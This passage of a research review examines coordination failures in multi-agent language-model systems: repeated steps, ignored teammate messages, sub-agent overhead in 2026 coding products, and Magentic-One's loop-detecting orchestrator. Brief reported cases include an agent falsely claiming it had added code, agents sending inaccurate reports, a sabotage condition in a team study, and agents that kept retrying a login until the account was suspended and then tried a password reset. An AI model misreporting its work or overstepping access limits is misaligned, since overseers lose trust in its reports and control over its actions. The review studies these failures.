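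The result is less informative about repetition, because Luan and colleagues do not break down the 108 repairs by category and the method may have worked mainly on other faults. Starting again without guidance repaired only 3 of the 69 failures whose primary label was repetition.

A failed run can succeed on a second attempt even if nobody has fixed the original fault, because results vary between attempts. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even with the model's temperature at zero. In another case, a task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because it lacked the weather records. A new run from the start didn't find them either, but it gave the accepted answer, 30%, by relying on general historical patterns.

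Researchers could use the replay tool to test directly whether repetition causes failure. They could take runs that contain a repeated step, replay each one up to that step, and continue it many times. In half the continuations the agent would repeat the step, and in the other half it would be told to move on. If the second group succeeded more often, the repetition was harmful. The test would need to include runs that originally succeeded, since a repeat may have helped there. None of these studies ran such a test, and Luan and colleagues' collection contains only failed runs.

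### Telling a harmless repeat from a harmful one

A label for repeated steps would be more useful if it also recorded whether the repeat produced new information. The second visit to the database did, while the second fetch of Stephen King's page apparently did not. Comparing the results of the original and repeated steps is a reasonable start, but an unchanged result can also be informative, as when a program's tests still pass after an edit.

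How much a repeated step harms a run depends on how much of the budget is left. Rereading a bank statement matters little when an agent has hours left. In the earlier Claude Code run that kept relaunching stalled sub-agents, the repeats used up time that the system needed to write the main program.

An agent can keep gathering new information that it never uses, such as by opening unfamiliar log files without getting closer to a diagnosis, so it also makes sense to check whether it has moved on to the next subgoal. Some orchestrators do something similar by counting steps without progress and making a new plan when the count gets too high.

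Sebin and colleagues recommend putting a loop detector outside the model to catch repeated tool calls. Gemini's and Kimi's successful runs contained a lot of repetition, so a detector that ended a run at the first repeat could stop many runs that would have succeeded. It would do better to act only when a repeat has brought nothing new and the agent has not reached another subgoal. That rule would still catch the system that kept returning to Stephen King's page.

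## Agents that ignore what their teammates tell them

A detector for repeated tool calls would miss one common kind of repeated work. If agent C reports that the totals are finished and agent B writes its own version anyway, B's history won't look repetitive.

### Between sending and acting

A teammate's message can affect an agent only if it reaches that agent's context. Some systems insert messages into the recipient's next prompt, while others leave them in a file that the recipient may never open. The message also has to arrive before the agent commits to a plan. An agent that has already done half of a task may well finish it despite the message.

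B must also be able to tell from the message what to do differently. B can't learn from "Good progress on the calculations" that a working function for the totals exists, or which file contains it.

An agent can receive a clear message in time and still follow its own plan. Cemri and colleagues give an example from a system in which agents review one another's solutions. A painter has 12 rooms to paint, needs seven hours for each and has finished five, so 49 hours of work remain. One agent calculated 14 hours. It then reviewed a teammate's solution, agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, and submitted 14 again. Better delivery or clearer wording would hardly have helped, since the agent had already accepted the correct answer.

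### One failed login, several possible causes

Sometimes an agent never sends the information its teammate needs. Cemri and colleagues describe a run of AppWorld in which the Supervisor agent holds the user's credentials and the Phone Agent has the documentation for the phone service. The Phone Agent therefore knows what format the username must have, but it doesn't tell the Supervisor, and the Supervisor doesn't ask. The login fails, the agents retry without the missing information, and the task fails after several attempts.

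Cemri and colleagues label this run as information withholding, but the same series of failed logins could have had other causes. If the Phone Agent had stated the format and the Supervisor had sent the old username anyway, the right label would be ignored input. If the format had dropped out of the Supervisor's context, the label would be loss of conversation history.

Withholding information and ignoring it also need different remedies. Instructing an agent to report login requirements at the start would fix the first problem, but it would not help if the Supervisor ignores the report. Counting failed logins is not enough to tell which remedy the system needs.

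### Two agents, two features and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ignored messages in programming. Its 652 tasks are built from 12 open-source software libraries, and each task has two features to add to the same version of a library. The features usually affect overlapping code, but they are compatible, and people had written a joint solution that passed all the tests. The features are fairly small, averaging 52 changed lines each.

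Each agent in a pair sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt, but they cannot see each other's files. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks succeeded.

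| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%, which doesn't match these counts.) Not all of this gap comes from poor communication, because a single agent can run both features together and fix whatever breaks, while the pair's changes are combined only after both agents have stopped.

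These models date from 2025, but a newer one had similar trouble. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash three times on each of 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. Agents succeeded in 21 of 90 runs when working in parallel and in 45 when working one after the other. The whole difference came from pairs that the benchmark marks as conflicting, where successes rose from 3 to 27 of 45 runs. On the other pairs, agents succeeded in 18 of 45 runs either way. The 30 pairs come from only seven groups of related features, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

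### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with messaging switched off. The average success rate was almost the same, 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without, even though agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

The messages did help before failed merges were repaired. When changes were merged with Git alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. Khatua and colleagues then applied two automatic repairs to the failed merges. One kept both agents' lines wherever they clashed, and the other used a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts. After these repairs, both groups of GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks. The messages therefore mostly prevented clashes that a program could also resolve afterwards, though they would still have helped a team with only Git.

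Pairs that began with a plan had fewer merge conflicts than those that didn't (29.4% compared with 51.5%), and pairs that avoided conflicts named more specific files and line numbers. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what those lines should do.

In one task, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first had to add a setting for whether capital letters matter, off by default, and the second a setting for reverse order. They exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers. The second agent then added both settings to avoid a conflict, duplicating its partner's work, and reported that the capital-letter setting was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither noticed the discrepancy.

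The instructions probably encouraged this. They told agents to prevent merge conflicts, specify exact line numbers and divide each file into separate sections, but put much less emphasis on agreeing how the features should behave. Khatua and colleagues had added much of this guidance after seeing earlier pairs of agents send vague messages and clash. The messages might have been more useful if the instructions had asked agents to confirm names, defaults and expected results.

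### Promises and expectations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and assigned each a cause. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work did not exist. They call this a failure of expectation, which is close to MAST's category of ignored input. Another 32% involved broken commitments, and the remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. These percentages are rough because the sample is only 50 runs and assigning causes depends on the reader's interpretation.

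In one of their examples, an ignored message led to duplicated work. One agent had to add a pattern for recognising GUIDs, a type of identifier, while its partner added a pattern for another type of code. The first agent explained that its pattern included the surrounding curly braces, and warned that there would be a conflict if the partner also added a GUID pattern. The partner then announced that it would add the complete section, including both patterns. Besides wasting tokens, the partner's duplicate replaced the correct GUID pattern in the merged program. It lacked the braces, and the tests failed.

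In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner had relied on the report and could not inspect the agent's copy of the code.

If reports are often false, an agent can have good reason to redo a teammate's work. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because models learn to ask for evidence and resist claims they cannot verify, but an agent whose partner works on a separate copy has to take some claims on trust. They have not tested this explanation, and the remedy they suggest does not depend on it. Agents could attach something checkable to their reports, such as the exact first line of a new function, which gives its name and inputs. For the household program, C would send B the first line of the totals function and the result of a test.

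### Debates in which a correction has no effect

Debates between agents make it easier to study messages that are received but have no effect, because every agent receives all the others' answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Groups usually had three, five or seven agents. In most tasks, the agents first answered independently, then read one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, for up to five rounds.

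The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model did most of the labelling, and one debate could get several labels. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of these debates and faulty group decisions in 83.4%. The other four categories were coordination, use of tools and evidence, reasoning, and communication. Several of the narrower labels cover cases where agents ignored information or failed to share it.

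| Label | Broad category | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Correction ignored or only weakly adopted | Recovery | 697 (21.7%) |
| Useful contradiction, test result or warning ignored | Recovery | 494 (15.4%) |
| Tool result or evidence ignored or not shared | Tools and evidence | 300 (9.3%) |
| Evidence or reasoning ignored or weakly challenged | Communication | 156 (4.9%) |
| Poor information sharing | Communication | 29 (0.9%) |

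The labels can overlap, so adding the rows does not give a valid total. At least 22% of the failed debates involved an ignored or weakly adopted correction, and the first three labels together cover at most 46% of them.

These rates apply only to incorrect debates with several rounds, so they don't show how often groups ignore a correction and still answer correctly. Pitre and colleagues also used a model to label 500 correct debates, and found recovery failures in 37% of them, compared with 94% of comparable failed debates. But they didn't tell the model the outcome of the correct debates, while for the failed debates they told it to explain a failure. That difference may account for some of the gap.

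The agents' answers give a measure that does not depend on these labels. In 7.9% of debates among three agents, a minority started with the correct answer and the group reached it. In 11.4%, the group overrode a correct minority. With seven agents, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%, so the larger groups were more likely to override a correct minority.

Groups that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as groups at the same stage that had not. Pitre and colleagues caution that this association may not be causal.

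They also tried to predict failures one round ahead, using a statistical model based on changes in answers and stated confidence but not on the text of the messages. They tested it on 304 debates, half of which ended in a correct answer. The model caught 69% of cases of premature agreement, and 60% of its warnings were right. For disagreements that the group would fail to resolve, the type of failure closest to ignored input, it caught 70% of cases, and 52% of its warnings were right. Its predictions of unresolved disagreement were correct for 58% of debates, compared with 55% for a system that never gives a warning.

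Pitre and colleagues promise "very high recall" in their introduction, but only rules much simpler than their warning system came close to that. One such rule, warning whenever agents disagreed, caught 97% of premature agreements but also raised many false alarms. The warning system did better when an agent had answered "unknown" and the group failed to recover. It caught 74% of those cases, and 88% of its warnings were right. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on a warning improves the final answer.

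Their debates also leave out software-development agents and long tasks in which agents work through shared files. An agent that keeps a wrong answer in a debate ignores its teammates without rewriting a finished file. The results are therefore better evidence of why messages fail than of how much duplicated work follows.

### Teams that compromise with their expert

An agent may also consider a message but give it too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise from organisational psychology, in which a team that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One agent received NASA's expert information. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking error was 79% larger than the expert agent's error when it worked alone. When the prompt identified the expert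 to the team, the error was still 82% larger.

In one discussion, the expert argued that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the team was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert, and those that deferred more did better. These are correlations, and the agents used small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini).

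Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five standard benchmarks. The teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% lower than they would have if they had chosen a correct answer whenever at least one member had it. This is a demanding comparison because it assumes the team can recognise which member is right on every question. On four of the five benchmarks, the teams were at most two percentage points behind their best single model.

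Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams struggle more with using their expert than with identifying it. The Moon exercise supports this, but the benchmark results are less clear. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, naming the most expert member for each question raised the team's score from 51% to 60%, close to the 62.3% that perfect selection would have given. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it raised the score from 28% to 36%, well short of the 47.5% for perfect selection. Telling agents whom to trust can therefore help a good deal, at least with newer models.

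Always deferring to a teammate would also be risky. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's results hardly suffered. They suspect that the agents' habit of compromising weakens a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's.

### Why 1.9% is probably too low

Ignored input makes up 1.9% of the failure labels in MAST. CooperBench's figure of 42% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of runs and comes from 50 failed runs on tasks designed to make agents' work overlap. Ignored input occurred in 96 (24%) of the 400 MAST runs with open models. Most of those 96 runs used the weaker model, CodeLlama (82 of its 200 runs, compared with 14 of 200 for Qwen).

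Annotators may also have filed some cases under other labels, as the published examples show for withheld information. In two runs of HyperAgent, the Navigator, which searches the code for the Planner, worked out a possible fix but reported only the relevant code. Cemri and colleagues labeled one of these runs as information withholding and the other as a mismatch between reasoning and action, a label that accounts for 13.2% of the total. In a third run, the Navigator also kept a proposed solution to itself, but they labeled that run as step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying the role.

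Annotators could easily miss cases of ignored input. They can label a step as repeated once they find two matching steps, but to label the cause as ignored input, they must also find the teammate's message, perhaps thousands of lines earlier, and judge that the agent had it and should have acted on it. An annotator who misses the message will record only the repetition. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that their automated annotator may confuse failures with similar symptoms, but they do not estimate how many cases of ignored input it missed. The 1.9% is therefore better read as the share that annotators recognised than as the share that occurred.

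## Repeated work in the coding agents of 2026

ChatDev and MetaGPT give every agent a fixed role before work begins. In current coding agents, the main agent decides during the run whether to start sub-agents, how many, and what each should do. Li and colleagues tested three of these products in configurations from July 2026: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K3. Each product attempted 354 programming tasks, once with sub-agents enabled and once with them disabled. The 2,124 runs used 11.2 billion tokens, which cost about $20,800 at standard prices.

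Codex's main agent starts sub-agents individually and keeps working while they run. Claude Code writes a script that launches groups of sub-agents in stages, and Kimi Code launches a batch and waits for all of them to return. On the hardest tasks in the study's longest benchmark, Claude Code started an average of 134 sub-agents per run and Kimi Code 67. Codex averaged at most three sub-agents at once.

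### More tokens and mixed results

The tasks came from five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes one reported problem in existing code, usually with a small change. The other four involve much more code. In RepoZero, the agent translates a library into another programming language, and in NL2Repo it builds a Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code it cannot see. In LoopsBench, it makes a long series of changes to one project, each depending on earlier ones.

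The table shows how many tasks each product solved with and without sub-agents.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex (with / without) | Claude Code (with / without) | Kimi Code (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71 / 71 | 59 / 83 | 59 / 77 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 61 / 60 | 40 / 64 | 58 / 56 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 15 / 9 | 17 / 15 | 12 / 15 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
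| LoopsBench | 28 | 7 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 7 |
| All | 354 | 154 / 146 | 122 / 164 | 136 / 155 |

With sub-agents enabled, the products used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens as without them. Only Codex solved more tasks overall, but its gain of eight tasks was not statistically significant, and it used 24.1 million tokens per solved task, compared with 7.7 million without sub-agents. Claude Code and Kimi Code solved fewer tasks, and their losses were statistically significant.

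Runs with sub-agents also took longer on average than runs without them in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where the averages differed by 0.2 minutes, probably because most runs reached the 40-minute limit with or without sub-agents.

Li and colleagues conclude that sub-agents help most on long tasks. The share of tests passed supports this. Averaged over the three products, sub-agents lowered that share by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which has the largest programs. The counts of solved tasks are less convincing. On LoopsBench, Claude Code solved four tasks only with sub-agents and none only without them, but chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. Across the four long benchmarks, the three products solved 223 tasks with sub-agents and 234 without.

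Claude Code's drop from 83 to 59 on short tasks is too large to be luck. But each product attempted each task only once in each mode, so the result on any single task is weak evidence. Codex solved 71 tasks in each mode, but nine of each 71 were tasks it failed in the other mode.

Tight deadlines probably explain some of the poor results. On ProgramBench, Claude Code passed an average of 0.5% of the tests with sub-agents and 1.8% without. Lyu and colleagues later ran Claude Code with the newer Opus 5.5 on ten ProgramBench tasks and allowed up to four hours. It passed 90.7% of the tests without sub-agents and 95.5% with them, at about three times the cost. The newer model and the different selection of tasks must account for part of that jump, but the longer time limit probably helped too, because an agent that spends 20 of its 40 minutes dividing up the work has only half its time left to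 do it.

### How coordination failed

Li and colleagues then read the traces of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents. Two annotators drew up a list of failure patterns from 50 traces. Two people then independently labelled each trace, with a kappa of 0.77, and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior colleague. This involved much more human reading than MAST, where a language model did most of the labelling. But the annotators also saw the test results and the matching run without sub-agents, and knowing that a run had failed may have made them look harder for a fault.

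They found 804 instances of failure in 650 of the runs (61%). The 28 patterns fall into four categories.

| Category | Instances | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 (33.2%) | An agent overwrites a deliverable (120) |
| Managing sub-agents during the run | 233 (29.0%) | A sub-agent stops before it has finished (128) |
| Dividing the task | 229 (28.5%) | Too many sub-agents use up the budget (154) |
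| Passing on information | 75 (9.3%) | A new sub-agent retries a job without the earlier findings (25) |

As in MAST, the percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. A run can receive a label and still succeed. In one RepoZero task, Claude Code had a finished program in the right place when it started a ten-minute wait for an unfinished sub-agent. The deadline then ended the run, but the program passed all 39 tests.

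Many of the common failures have little to do with repetition. For example, Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. Its main agent wrote the shared code, divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and gave each of them specific files. This division of labour was sensible, but the main agent then waited for the whole batch, assuming that sub-agents had two hours when the entire run had 40 minutes. Only two reported back before the deadline stopped the other 18, and the main agent never got to check or combine the pieces. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

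### Repetition under other names

The label closest to step repetition is "unchanged retry", in which a replacement sub-agent repeats its predecessor's work without inheriting its progress. It accounts for 25 of the 804 instances (3.1%). If annotators used it at most once per run, it appears in about 2.4% of runs.

The run described earlier has this label. The task was to translate part of the Clipper library into Rust, and Claude Code kept relaunching stalled sub-agents that were supposed to design the new program but reread the same source code. The main agent could have given the second sub-agent either the first one's findings or a smaller job.

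Passing on findings does not always prevent repeated work, however. When Claude Code had to translate base58, a library for encoding data, its workflow script collected up to 60 findings from each investigation into a brief of 80,000 characters. The sub-agent that received it investigated the environment, the source code and the error messages again, and had not written the required file when the run ended. The sub-agent more likely struggled because it could not tell which findings to rely on and what to do next than because the brief was too long. At roughly four characters per token, the brief would have been about 20,000 tokens, which should fit easily in a current model's context.

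The sub-agent in the base58 run clearly repeated earlier steps, but Li and colleagues label the run as an overloaded handoff, so the 3.1% doesn't include it.

Duplicated work can also be counted under "concurrent writes", the most common of the 13 subcategories, with 213 instances (26.5%). When Codex attempted the same Clipper task as Claude Code, its main agent wrote and built the main program file and its supporting modules. A sub-agent then replaced that file with its own, differently organised version, so two agents had written the same part of the program and the main agent had to reconcile their versions. The result passed the official test.

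Nobody has counted how many of the 213 instances are like this one. Two agents can also conflict without duplicating work, for example by adding different functions to the same file. Codex had the most trouble with concurrent writes, which made up 62.9% of its failure labels. This may be because its main agent keeps editing the shared files while its sub-agents work on them.

### The missing label for duplication

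None of the 28 patterns covers the simplest case, in which two sub-agents do the same job in separate files and neither overwrites the other's work. Either this rarely happens when a main agent assigns the work, or the annotators were not looking for it.

The seqtk run supports the first explanation. All 20 sub-agents started within 11 seconds, so none could have seen what the others were doing. If each had picked one of the 22 commands at random, they would have covered only about 13 of them, and nearly seven sub-agents would have duplicated another's work. The main agent assigned the commands, so the sub-agents did not have to choose.

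CooperBench (2026) reports a rerun of the paired programming tasks from the previous section with a newer model, GPT-5.5. In 32% of pairs sharing a code repository, both agents submitted identical changes because they had pulled in each other's work until only one feature was left. This never happened when one agent led and combined the work. Teams with a leader solved 61% of tasks, compared with 51% for pairs without one and 56% for a single agent. Those teams also had a shared task list and shared notes, so the leader may not account for all of the improvement. Identical changes also don't prove that both agents did the work, because one may have copied the other's.

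A main agent that divides a task among sub-agents can leave gaps between the parts. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, Codex rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed access to part of the core that no agent had provided. This gap caused the failures on 69 of the 76 tests that only the single-agent version passed.

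There is also good reason to think the annotators missed some repetition. Khatua and colleagues had a label for overlapping work, and it was the most common symptom in their failed pairs, at 33.2%. A high figure was likely because their tasks forced two agents without a leader to edit related code, but the result still shows that annotators find duplication when they have a category for it.

Repeated reading is especially easy to miss because it leaves no trace in the finished program. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, searched for it automatically. They ran Claude Code on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Sonnet 4.6 as the main agent and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for sub-agents. Whenever an agent retrieved at least five lines of code, their program checked whether an earlier retrieval had already covered all of them.

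Such rereading occurred in 64% of the tasks. In 50.15% of the cases, the main agent retrieved code that a sub-agent had already read. In one task, fixing a bug in the web framework Django, the main agent reread 105 lines from two files that its sub-agent had explored. Claude Code's sub-agents return summaries instead of the code itself, and the main agent can't edit lines it has never seen. Once Claude Code had delegated the first reading, the main agent had to do a second, so the waste came from the design of the handoff.

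Rereading accounted for 5% of the average task's cost. Hu and colleagues also tried a search tool that returns complete functions and their connections, which cut rereading in Claude Code by 84% on a second set of 200 tasks. The average cost did not fall and may have risen. The tool's answers were long, and the main agent stopped using its cheap sub-agents. Seven general instructions, such as reusing code already in the context, reduced rereading by 65% and cost by 14%, although the share of tasks solved fell from 75% to 73.5%.

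### Has repetition declined since ChatDev?

Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failure labels in MAST, and unchanged retries made up 3.1% in the newer study. The two labels cover different behavior, so the lower share doesn't show that repetition has declined. The MAST label covers any needless repeat, including an agent repeating its own step, while an unchanged retry requires a replacement sub-agent that starts a job over. The other labels on the two lists also differ, which affects every share.

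The models, tasks and frameworks have also changed. A hundred sub-agents in a Claude Code run have many chances to overwrite each other's files, while ChatDev's agents had few because they mostly took turns on small programs.

Direct counts show that agents still repeat themselves. Hu and colleagues counted a repeated test as needless only if the agent had not changed the program since the test's last run. Claude Code repeated tests needlessly in about half of the tasks. In the Django task, it ran one test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same missing-module error.

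Repetition still depends heavily on the program around the model. Hu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source program in which a single agent works through shell commands. Rereading, repeated tests and rewriting nearly identical scripts accounted for 21.2% of Mini-SWE-Agent's costs and 6.9% of Claude Code's. One reason is that Claude Code's tools show line numbers and report what an edit changed, so the agent has less need to look again. Starting sub-agents created a new kind of rereading in Claude Code, but the single agent with poorer tools still repeated far more.

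### When a second attempt pays

Duplicated work sometimes improved the result. Li and colleagues examined 131 pairs of runs in which the version with sub-agents did better or finished much sooner. One pair included the Halite run described earlier, in which Codex combined two separate builds and passed 292 of 391 tests, while the run without sub-agents passed none. In another task, sub-agents rebuilt the Python library unidecode from two different versions. The main agent compared their work and kept the tables from the newer version. With those tables, it passed more tests than the run without sub-agents.

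The 131 pairs can't show how often duplication helps, because Li and colleagues chose them for their good outcomes. The Halite comparison also exaggerates the benefit, because the single agent's program scored zero for failing to build, and a second attempt might have fixed that. A fairer test would compare the team with the better of two separate attempts by a single agent.

How much should extra attempts help? Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a reliable scorer picks the best of $N$ independent attempts. The expected result is

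$$\mu + \sigma a_N,$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from two attempts to ten therefore adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred. With near-identical attempts, $\sigma$ is close to zero, and so is the gain.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to explain experiments on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours each. Fifty separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that a hundred achieved.

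Ten teams of ten agents, each with its own forum for sharing results, beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of a hundred on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Agents that read each other's posts could build on the best solution so far, but they also copied it. A very large team therefore tended to settle on one approach, while separate teams could still try different ones.

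When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. The result may not carry over to building a large program, which requires dividing the work and combining the parts.

All of this depends on a scorer. Codex's main agent could check its Halite program against the original, but most software projects have no finished copy to compare with. Without a reliable test, the main agent might throw away the better version.

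A single agent can also sometimes provide the second look itself. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 percentage points and its cost by 275%. Telling a single agent to probe the original program before writing any code raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same instruction no longer helped, and sub-agents added only 2.8 points. Working alone, the newer model already spent longer on its work and solved more of each task.

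## Orchestrators that plan, delegate and check for loops

The coding products of 2026 mostly let the main agent decide how to divide the work. Two earlier systems gave their orchestrators more explicit procedures. Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in November 2024, has an orchestrator that checks for repetition and makes a new plan when the team is stuck. The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 tries to divide a question so that its sub-agents don't duplicate each other's work.

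### Magentic-One's two ledgers

In *Magentic-One* (2024), Fourney, Bansal and colleagues describe an Orchestrator with four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which needs no language model, runs them. The Orchestrator works in two nested loops and keeps a written record, or ledger, for each.

The outer loop starts when a task arrives. The Orchestrator uses a *task ledger* to list the facts it already has, the facts the team must look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then writes a plan that assigns each step to a specialist. The plan is ordinary text, and the agents don't have to follow it exactly.

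The inner loop runs once for every action. The Orchestrator reads the task ledger and the conversation so far, and fills in the *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

1. Has the team completed the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent receive?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. When the counter exceeds 2, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their histories and start again from that plan.

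The counter allows a few repeats, which makes sense because many successful runs contain some. Clearing the histories is riskier. It removes the failed attempts that might lead an agent to repeat the same step, but it also removes any useful finding that the Orchestrator didn't copy into the ledger. An agent may then have to find it again.

### A repeated search, step by step

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, recorded the kind of loop that the stall counter should catch. Their own system, which had an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent, was asked about the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem. It ran the same search twice, opened the Poetry Foundation's page twice and a page on another site twice, and then went back to the Poetry Foundation. Every request succeeded, but the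 run ended without an answer after 11,749 tokens.

Suppose Magentic-One received this question and started in a similar way. The steps in this table are invented, but the counter follows Magentic-One's rules.

| Step | WebSurfer's action | Orchestrator's judgement | Stall counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the poem | Progress: it found a page with the poem | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the page and reports the text | Progress: the team has the words | 0 |
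| 3 | Runs the same search | Repetition | 1 |
| 4 | Opens the same page | Repetition | 2 |
| 5 | Runs the same search again | Repetition | 3 |

The counter is now above 2, so the Orchestrator returns to the task ledger. It might note that the team has found the poem but the extracted text has lost the spaces at the start of each line. The new plan could be to scroll to the poem and examine a screenshot, which WebSurfer provides along with its written description.

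But the Orchestrator could also use the new plan to tell WebSurfer to search more carefully, and the team would probably get stuck again. The quality of the plan depends on the model, since the counter only determines when to write a new one.

### What the ledgers contributed

Fourney and colleagues tested the Orchestrator on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions often require browsing, reading files or writing code. When they replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler version that only chose which agent would act next, the system solved 31% fewer tasks. Removing one of the specialist agents instead reduced performance by between 21% and 39%.

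The full Orchestrator is clearly useful, but the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from catching loops, because the simpler version also lacked a plan, a record of facts and explicit instructions for the agents. A more informative comparison would remove only the stall counter.

Agents still repeated themselves with the ledgers in place. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run, label the problems and merge similar labels. The most common label was "persistent-inefficient-actions", for agents that kept doing something unproductive without changing their approach. For example, WebSurfer kept running failing searches without changing the query, and the Orchestrator repeatedly directed agents to follow a flawed approach, even though it was supposed to detect this kind of repetition.

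GPT-4o's labels are too rough to give a reliable rate. The list of errors includes a label for tasks that agents completed successfully. One example of poor communication describes two agents opening order histories "simultaneously", although the Orchestrator selects one agent at a time.

Repetition can also do more than waste tokens. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password.

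Cemri and colleagues later included 195 Magentic-One runs on GAIA, all using GPT-4o, in their collection. They had developed MAST without Magentic-One or OpenManus, so they tested whether people could apply its categories to these two systems, and obtained a kappa of 0.79. They do not single out Magentic-One for step repetition, but this is only weak evidence that the ledgers help, because the systems worked on different tasks.

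The ledgers also last for only one task. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, many tasks share steps such as finding a user's profile. Magentic-One's agents had to work out these steps each time because nothing carried over between tasks.

### Can a model tell that its team is stuck?

The stall counter works only if the Orchestrator detects stalls. Suppose it detects each stalled step with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the counter never goes down. The Orchestrator then makes a new plan after an average of $3/q$ stalled steps, which is three if it detects every stalled step and six if it detects half of them. Occasional misses therefore only delay the new plan. But if the model consistently classifies repetition as progress, the counter never rises, and the run continues until it reaches a limit on time or attempts.

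Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found that an agent repeatedly revising its work on an open-ended task consistently overrated its own revisions. It called all 54 of them improvements, but tests with simulated users showed that 56% brought no gain or made the work worse. A stronger judge read the whole product and the changes, but 44% of the revisions it accepted made the work worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

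On a second task, where the product itself showed whether it met the requirements, the same judge no longer mistook stagnation for progress. Park and Choi's study is a small pilot and did not test Magentic-One, but it suggests that an orchestrator may be better at spotting an exact repeat of an earlier search, which is visible in the conversation, than at judging whether a new search has brought the answer closer.

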